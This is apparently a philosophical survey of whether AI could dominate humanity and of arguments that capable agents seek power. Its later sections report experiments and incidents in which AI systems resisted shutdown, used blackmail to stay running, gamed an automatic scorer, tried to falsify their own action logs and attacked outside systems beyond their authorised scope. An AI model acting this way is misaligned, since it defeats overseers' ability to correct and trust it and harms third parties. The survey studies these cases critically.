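Pettit and Lovett hold that to be dominated is to have a master, and that a master must be able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. On this view, a machine with no will of its own cannot dominate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a test case, the "algo-bosses" used in some warehouses. These programs assign workloads and can cut slow workers' hours or dismiss them, and the workers usually have no way to contest the decision. Lovett would say that the company dominates the workers through the software. Other philosophers, including Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, think that social structures and norms can dominate people even when no particular person is their master.

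*Making Sense of Digital Domination* starts from Pettit's account of domination and applies the term directly to AI systems. It argues that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold accountable, because regulation is ineffective, and that such a system therefore has arbitrary power over the people subject to it.

The stricter view fits the warehouse better, because someone at the company chose the software and can change its settings, and calling the program the master excuses that person. The view fits less well when nobody can alter or stop the system. If such a system also had no will, the people under it would have no master, but they would still face a danger that human beings had made and lost control of, like a town below an unstable dam.

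Some AI systems might have enough of a will to dominate people, though. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. This description doesn't require consciousness. Republican theorists already accept that organised groups can be agents and can dominate people, and hardly anyone thinks a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. By the same reasoning, a machine that pursued its goals as steadily as a company does could dominate people.

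### Whether losing control would itself be a catastrophe

Tarsney gives three reasons why a superhuman AI agent's pursuit of power might be catastrophic. The first is that humanity's loss of power might be a catastrophe in itself. The other two depend on what the agent does, since it might use its power for terrible ends, or kill or enslave people to get it.

Bales mostly leaves that question open, but he corrects the common assumption that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it. That is true of domination, since one party can dominate only if another is dominated, but not of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and able to do much more, and everyone else gains as well. The usual argument that machines would want power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about power-to, so concluding that humans would be disempowered takes a further step.

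Bales finds several such steps. Machines might take resources that people need, or they might control people to use their labour or to prevent them from switching the machines off. But the motive for control applies only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where machines are strong enough to rule us but weak enough to need our labour or be threatened by our resistance. Even then, trade might serve them better than force. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if machines are far more capable than we are and pursue unbounded goals, but he regards the arguments for those assumptions as speculative.

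Bales's most interesting case is one in which humans keep the Earth and flourish there, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody gives the humans orders, but they have no say in almost all of what civilisation goes on to do. Bales leaves open whether this is disempowerment at all. He says that if the machines had moral status and far outnumbered us, then once they existed, their greater influence might even be just. It would not follow that we should want to create them. He also says that a cruel human dictator's loss of control is different from the loss of democratic control.

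These examples suggest that losing control would be bad, but not in itself as bad as extinction. Most people in history had no say in where civilisation was heading, and many lived under kings, landlords or husbands who could interfere with them at will. That was unjust, but many of their lives were still worth living. A machine takeover would be worse than a bad reign mainly because nobody could end it. Kings die and regimes fall, but an error in the goals of a machine that nobody could remove might never be corrected. Losing control would therefore be bad mostly because of what could follow from it.

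### Whether wise machines should rule

If machines ruled well, perhaps very little bad would follow. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that a world of machine-run corporations would be much like ours, only better, with cheap goods and more leisure. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that we want "to be the family pet". These cheerful forecasts do little to answer Sparrow, but Luck offers an argument.

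Luck observes that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God, who could interfere with us at will and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A friendly AI that could act against human interests would save the aliens, while one that couldn't would leave them to die. The AI that can save them dominates humanity, but it is plainly the better one to have.

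Luck adds the example of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing parents' power over their children would not be worth the care and intimacy the children would lose. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone can still stop us for the right reasons.

This shows that domination can be worth accepting if the dominator is reliably good. Sparrow doesn't quite deny this, since he grants that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets. But God, in Luck's argument, is perfectly good by definition, while a machine would be good only if its makers succeeded in making it good. The comparison with parents is also doubtful, because courts and neighbours keep some check on parents, and children grow up. Luck himself says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

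*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) draws on older arguments against rule by experts. The philosopher David Estlund holds that knowing better does not give anyone the right to be in charge. A doctor who knows far more than her patient still needs his consent to operate. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to experts. On his account, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this from its record without following its reasoning, but they must be able to assess the record for themselves, and Rost argues that they might be unable to do so with a superintelligence. He also argues that the usual checks on power would weaken together. Legislators or judges can independently find a central bank's mistakes, but every check on a ruler far cleverer than all of them would depend on the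 same inadequate human oversight.

Estlund's distinction also suggests that people could have much of what wise machines offer without obeying them. A machine can design a drug or plan a railway as an adviser. Advice fails when people ignore it, as they often do about war and pollution, and as Luck's decadent humans do. The case for machine rule therefore depends on whether machines would handle such failures so much better than human institutions do that the benefit would justify the risk of being unable to dismiss them. A trial period would provide some evidence, but people would have to be able to end it, and while they could, the machines would not yet dominate them.

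## Whether capable machines would seek power over humans

Hardly anyone proposes handing the world to a machine for the sake of good government. If machines ever dominate us, it will more probably be because some of them took power or gathered it unnoticed. Turing expected machines to take control, but he didn't explain why they would want to. Philosophers and AI researchers have since argued that power is useful for almost any goal a machine might have, so a machine could seek it without being ambitious or disliking people.

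An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants as a means to something else. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will build very capable AI systems that are agents.
2. High intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so the final goals of these systems may differ from ours.
3. Power helps an agent to achieve almost any final goal.
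4. Developers cannot reliably remove a tendency to seek power before they put a system to use.
5. Therefore some capable AI systems will seek power over humans.

Philosophers call the claim about intelligence in premise 2 the orthogonality thesis, and premise 3 is a form of instrumental convergence. The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support. A tendency that nobody can reliably remove might still be absent from a given system, or might be outweighed by the system's other goals. A safer conclusion would be that some capable systems may well seek power, which is still alarming.

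### Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. One of his examples was a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, since it could win no games while off, and it would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and, with a few exceptions, protect their goals from modification. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

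In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two claims that Omohundro had treated as one. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence's only final goal might be to make paperclips. Instrumental convergence holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. A paperclip maximiser would protect its goal as carefully as its own existence because, as Tarsney explains, changing its goal to making fewer paperclips would probably result in fewer paperclips.

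*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, focuses on power itself, which Omohundro and Bostrom said little about. Carlsmith worries about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having more power over people.

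Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. An employee who steals from the company is misaligned, while one who gives a bad presentation is only incompetent. The difference matters most after something has gone wrong. A capable agent with the wrong objectives might try to spread and to outwit the people cleaning up after it, which nuclear contamination does not do. Carlsmith adds two steps, that this power-seeking would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone and that the result would be an existential catastrophe. In 2022 he put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at over 10 per cent.

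### Whether the systems will be agents

People might get much of what they want from AI without building agents. A program that translates a contract or classifies a protein doesn't need to plan. Carlsmith also imagines automating a chief executive's strategic planning with separate programs. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, and a third would predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical. But he points out that the combination would plan to achieve an objective, even though none of the parts did.

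He expects people to build agents mainly because they are useful. Anyone who wants to run a profitable business or a successful experiment has to choose actions by their likely results, often in situations too new for trial and error. He was cautious about this in 2021 because people had often wrongly claimed that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task. Companies now sell language models as agents, which leaves less room for doubt. A user states an objective, the model produces a plan, and software carries it out and returns the results to the model.

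*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises takeover scenarios for treating an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer", with one goal that determines everything else it wants. Humans evolved without such a goal, and the paper argues that truly intelligent machines, having learned from texts that express a great variety of human values, would have to be just as flexible. This is a good objection to the paperclip maximiser but a weaker one to Carlsmith, because some people seek power despite having many goals, and he doesn't assume that a system's objectives are simple, long-term or constant, or that the system maximises anything.

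### Intelligence and the will to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fear of a machine takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. Humans have both intelligence and a taste for dominance, he wrote, because they are products of natural selection, which is a competitive process. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in 2019. They wrote that AI systems never had to evolve, so they have no survival instinct and no impulse to dominate.

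Bostrom could agree with nearly all of this. His orthogonality thesis is more or less the claim that intelligence brings no particular motive with it, and it supports inborn benevolence no more than inborn ambition. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, as long as it has a goal and knows it can't reach that goal while off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accordingly call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. They add that not every capable AI must seek power, and that the value of resources or continued operation to a system depends on the system and its constraints. Pinker and LeCun are right that resentful robots in films are a poor guide to the danger, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on machines resenting anyone.

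In a 2022 article on existential risk and orthogonality, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon found a different fault in the argument. They think it uses "intelligence" in two senses, which would make it invalid. To escape our control, machines would need general intelligence, the broad ability that made humans dominant, which includes thinking about whether one's goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to ends one already has. A machine with general intelligence could consider whether turning the Earth into paperclips makes sense, and might conclude that it doesn't.

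A defender can reply by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Being very good at science, strategy, hacking and persuasion doesn't obviously require good judgement about what to live for. An agent that reviews its goals must judge them by some standard, and if that standard is its own, it may keep the goal of making paperclips. Müller and Cannon would have the stronger case if reflection led every sufficiently intelligent being to the same moral truths and also moved it to act on them. Some philosophers believe this, but it would be rash to rely on it.

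Still, the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. It doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to have a goal like making paperclips, and developers don't choose goals at random.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to show mathematically that the worry about power does not come from picturing machines as people. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a building, and collects a reward in each. A reward function lists the reward for every state and stands for the agent's goal. They measure the agent's power in a state *s* by how well it could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

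POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the largest total reward the agent can expect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step's reward relative to the previous step's, so an agent with γ close to 1 weights distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent cannot change. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

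Suppose that every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After a shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, and its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state can pick the better of the two. The average of the higher of two such numbers is 2/3, so this agent has more power.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that turning right gives the agent a copy of every option that turning left gives, plus some others. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping each left option's reward with that of its copy on the right makes right the better choice. This pairs every reward function that favours left with one that favours right, so among all the ways to rearrange the same rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

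Turner and colleagues apply a version of this argument to shutdown. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run usually does better to avoid ending up in a given state it cannot leave. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other end points within reach. Most possible reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

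They conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, without proof, that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering others.

Even the connection between power and choice is looser than their title suggests. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time when the rewards are random. Power is an average over goals, so an option that is much better for a few goals can have more power than one that is slightly better for most.

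*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a more awkward problem. Suppose that engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, the rest of the world has three, and rewards are assigned to states at random, the highest reward will be in Dreamland about 97 per cent of the time, so most agents should go there. If this would work on real machines, the danger is easy to avoid. If it wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states was also a poor way to predict how the agent would respond to shutdown.

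Thorstad also doubts that rearranging goals tells us much about real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these outcomes would make him a robber, and if enough crimes such as blackmail and murder were added to the list, most rearrangements would make him a criminal. But his character wasn't formed by shuffling outcomes, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point when they write that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour. The theorem is a reasonable guide to the goals of an agent we know nothing about, but developers do know something about their agents.

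### Power in decision trees

Turner assumes an agent that maximises a sum of rewards in a rather special kind of environment. Tarsney wanted a result with fewer assumptions, so he uses decision trees, in which an agent makes choices and chance events happen until the agent reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The agent assigns each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

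Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. He requires the draw to treat all outcomes alike, allow every combination of utilities, and be practically certain to produce an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. If two options are equally good, the agent picks between them at random.

Take three outcomes, A, B and C. If the agent goes left, it gets A. If it goes right, it can choose between B and C. Suppose that it gives its favourite outcome a utility of 1, the next 0.5 and the last 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers:

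| Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Best on the left | Best on the right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Left |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Left |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |

Four of the six goals favour going right, which keeps an option open. If going right also allowed the agent to choose A, no goal would favour going left. Agents that like A best would be indifferent, and half of them would go right, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal would go right five times in six.

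Tarsney defines power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) an agent can bring about, and he makes "range" precise in four ways. For each, he proves how likely a random agent is to prefer the more powerful of two positions.

| Sense of power | When position X gives more power than position Y | Chance that a random agent picks X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | More than 50% |
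| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least 50% |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More than 50% |

Several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists fit these definitions. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, the one that results from doing nothing. A surviving agent can also do nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power and nearly always more. The same is true of free information, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Money or computing power might improve an agent's chances whatever its goals, though Tarsney admits that this involves considerable idealisation.

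The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if power just means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that his results also apply when gaining power requires a sacrifice. If X offers more power than Y in the sense of interiority, the agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome for a chance of reaching X. This is a substantive prediction, but real options will rarely meet his demanding definitions of inclusion and interiority, because nearly every choice closes off something.

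The looser senses of power apply more often but are less useful for predicting what an agent will do. In one of Tarsney's decision trees, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down gives more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. But an agent will go up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first, and a random agent is equally likely to do either.

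### When power does not rank the options

Some options can't be ranked by power. For example, an agent might again face three outcomes, but choose between a veto and a boost. With the veto, it eliminates one outcome, and the other two become equally likely. With the boost, it raises one outcome's probability to 3/5, and the others get 1/5 each.

| Agent | Its utilities | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
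|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that likes most of the possible outcomes would prefer the power to veto the bad one, while an agent that likes only one outcome would prefer the power to boost its probability. Neither position is more powerful than the other in any of Tarsney's four senses. Suppose an agent's best, middle and worst outcomes have utilities 1, *m* and 0. The veto is then worth (1 + *m*)/2 and the boost 3/5 + *m*/5, so the veto is better if *m* is greater than 1/3. To predict which the agent will choose, we have to know how much it values its middle outcome.

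Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options, by power or by anything else, will always match what random agents are likely to choose. If we know only that an agent has some goals, then in some situations we cannot predict even roughly what it will do.

He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could be better off without it. How much such an agent would risk for it depends on how good its prospects already are. Suppose an agent gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and each is equally likely if it does nothing. Its prospects are worth 0.5 and absolute power would be worth 1, so it would accept nearly a 50 per cent risk of the worst outcome to try to gain that power. If its prospects were already worth 0.95, it would accept less than 5 per cent.

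Nobody will ever have absolute power in this strict sense, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of machines with a good chance of getting that much power. It may be of relatively little use in a world more like ours, where even the most powerful have rivals and must give up a quiet life to pursue power. So the argument is most convincing for machines that far exceed us, like those Turing imagined, and much less convincing for an AI system surrounded by competent people and other AI systems.

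Power of this kind is what Bales calls power-to, so it doesn't have to be power over anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so meek that any of them could get whatever she asked for. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and humans often won't. A machine that wanted more computing power than its owners would give it might well come into conflict with them, but that depends on how much it wanted and what its owners did.

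### From usefulness to takeover

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow also gives imaginary agents random desires and finds three biases. Rational agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, protect their current desires, and give them more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. A bias is also weaker than the default outcome that Bostrom predicted. In the first tree, a third of agents still go left despite the bias towards going right. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance because an agent would have fewer others to interact with.

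Tarsney rightly answers that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". But percentages like this one are calculated for randomly chosen goals, and Tarsney says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for power to promote a goal. Philosophers have suggested that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, or if it fits the goal in some other way. Sharadin argues that both accounts undermine the frightening conclusions. His question is a fair one to put to Bostrom, since "more probable" always means more probable than something else. A machine that is already almost certain to fill its paperclip order would gain very little from conquering the steel industry, though it would gain a lot if it would otherwise fail.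 Tarsney's version is less exposed to this objection, because for an agent that maximises expected utility there is a definite answer to how much better off it would be with more power.

Thorstad's own criticism is the most useful of these, because it identifies what a defender still has to prove. He separates three claims:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals.
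- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Only the last claim supports the fear of domination, and most arguments establish something closer to the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

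The bank example shows that wanting power doesn't imply being willing to do anything to get it. It is less reassuring about machines, because Thorstad's other values restrain him, and the worry is about agents that lack such values or hold them too weakly. He observes that very few humans try to rule the world, partly because they don't find the prospect appealing. A few have tried, though, and one capable machine with similar desires could be enough to pose the danger. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sensibly concludes that critics of this sort don't remove the safety concern but do "change the empirical burden". Anyone who claims that a system would seek dangerous amounts of power should have some evidence about that system's values.

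### Whether developers could train the tendency away

Carlsmith thinks it may be much harder to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways than to build one that does but still looks attractive enough to deploy. Tarsney claims more modestly that it is hard to be very confident, before using a system in the world, that training has removed a tendency. He is unsure how difficult the problem will be.

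Training can go wrong in two familiar ways. First, the designer may reward something that only resembles what they want. One agent was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for reducing the number of dry ones it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Second, a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests when it was in a place with plenty of keys.

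Thorstad accepts both examples but denies that they show misalignment severe enough to threaten humanity. Some misalignment is harmless, such as a machine that slightly overrates green tea. To threaten humanity, a machine would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to get it. He thinks this less likely in systems that understand ordinary language. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gave everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which replied that it would not do this because its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm.

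The reply is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the instruction, but poor evidence of how a far more capable system would behave. A system could understand what people value without caring about it, as a swindler does, so a misaligned system might give the same answer. Thorstad makes a similar point in the same paper, writing that a machine that wanted to disempower us would hardly serve its goals by telling us its plans.

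Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a fuller case for optimism in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent, as they describe it, is a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to decide what to do next. Its designers can tell it in English to water the tomatoes, without having to devise a numerical measure of well-watered tomatoes. It pursues the goal written in its text, so it is less likely to have picked up an unintended one in training. People can also read its plans.

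These are real advantages over the agent with the bucket, but the argument fits the agents of 2023 better than later ones. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks, and this can bring back the problem of rewarding the wrong thing. An instruction in English helps only as far as the model is disposed to follow it, and that disposition comes from training. Reading a model's plans helps only if the model acts on what it writes, which people can find out only by testing it.

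## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

Since 2025, researchers have staged situations in which a language model could resist shutdown or hurt somebody to finish a job. In 2026, a series of accidents added to the evidence from these experiments.

An AI system might do something its users would object to for several different reasons, and so might a handyman who comes to mend a gutter. If he also cuts down the apple tree because he thought the family wanted it gone, he has exceeded his task. If he takes a neighbour's ladder without asking, he is seeking means to his task. If he changes the locks and keeps the keys so that the family must do as he says, he wants power over people. Only the last of these is domination. But if the argument from instrumental convergence is right, a capable enough handyman who takes ladders might also change the locks, since controlling the house would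 help with almost any job.

### Blackmail in an imaginary company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments in which language models worked for simulated companies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the scenario that drew the most attention. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

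Anthropic also tested other companies' models. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic reported that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to behave this way. They blackmailed people, leaked company secrets and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

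The experiment bears on two premises of the power-seeking argument. Claude used leverage over a person to stay in operation, as one would expect if power is useful for most goals. The training that models had received by mid-2025 had not reliably removed this tendency. But the experimenters had put both a threat to the model and a means of countering it in a handful of emails. Characters in thrillers usually use such leverage, and a model trained on a great many thrillers may have been continuing a familiar story. The result shows that models could behave like this, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

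### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, ran a simpler test many more times. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned it that asking for the next problem would set off a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

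Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and to 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The figure dropped to 2 per cent only when they told it to put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". Oddly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing orders.

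In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for the cause of the resistance to shutdown by examining the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out as it worked. They found that the model resisted in a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. When they made it clear that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance vanished. According to Thorstad, it also vanished in three leading models when the researchers explained that the shutdown was happening because someone was about to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. A system with a survival instinct would be very unlikely to stop resisting for that reason.

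So these models probably resisted shutdown for some reason other than valuing their own existence. But Omohundro's chess robot needs no survival instinct either, and the models in Palisade's test behaved much as he predicted, with maths problems in place of chess. Palisade's own title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. The DeepMind result is stronger evidence against a different premise, that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency, because here a clearer sentence in the instructions was enough. This is reassuring as long as whoever writes the instructions foresees the conflict.

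Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that these experiments tell us much about whether a system would resist when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Palisade's test was one study of one task, with only some maths problems at stake, and most of the models rarely resisted once they had clear instructions. Before a catastrophe, a system that cared at all about human welfare would also have a reason to stop that it doesn't have during a maths test. These are good points, except perhaps the one about most of the models, because the models that resisted most were also the most capable, and the fear is about machines more capable still.

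In a University of California study that Fortune (2026) describes, models acted to preserve other AI models, and did so more often when they had information that the scenario included other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a human habit of protecting others, or have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". If they were copying, their behaviour is better evidence about the text they learned from than about what is useful to an agent.

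### Apes and anecdotes

The phrase "AI solidarity" would worry Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some apes learned many signs, and their trainers reported remarkable conversations, but much of the signing turned out to be imitation or a way of getting food. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers credited animals with human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and had no strong theory to test. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

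The critics' complaint about anecdotes applies more to the blackmail story than to Palisade's 100,000 trials. DeepMind's follow-up is a good example of the work they ask for, because it tested a supposed motive by changing the instructions. Their warning against attributing human traits to AI applies more widely, including to ordinary verbs in any account of this subject. Saying that an agent "wanted" something means that its actions and written reasoning suggested that aim. Nobody knows how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what produces the actions.

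Critics can no longer object, as they could in 2025, that nearly all the evidence comes from situations that researchers invented.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known faults in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and penetrated deep into its systems.

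Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Because of unnoticed flaws in the test, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents began to look for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search, and the agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

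The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check.

METR used an AI model to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
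|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. They relied for most of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and admitted that they would have had difficulty telling if it misled them.

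The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely stopped for that reason. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent decided to take no part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because this would be manipulating a real person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

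The agents had a goal, found that the permitted ways of reaching it were blocked, and used ways they had themselves described as unauthorised, so this doesn't look like a misunderstanding.

### Incidents before and after

The Hugging Face incident was the largest of its kind, but there were others. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reported that British researchers had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in permissive tests that involved real outside systems. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into a national health database in Australia during research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own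 AI*. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

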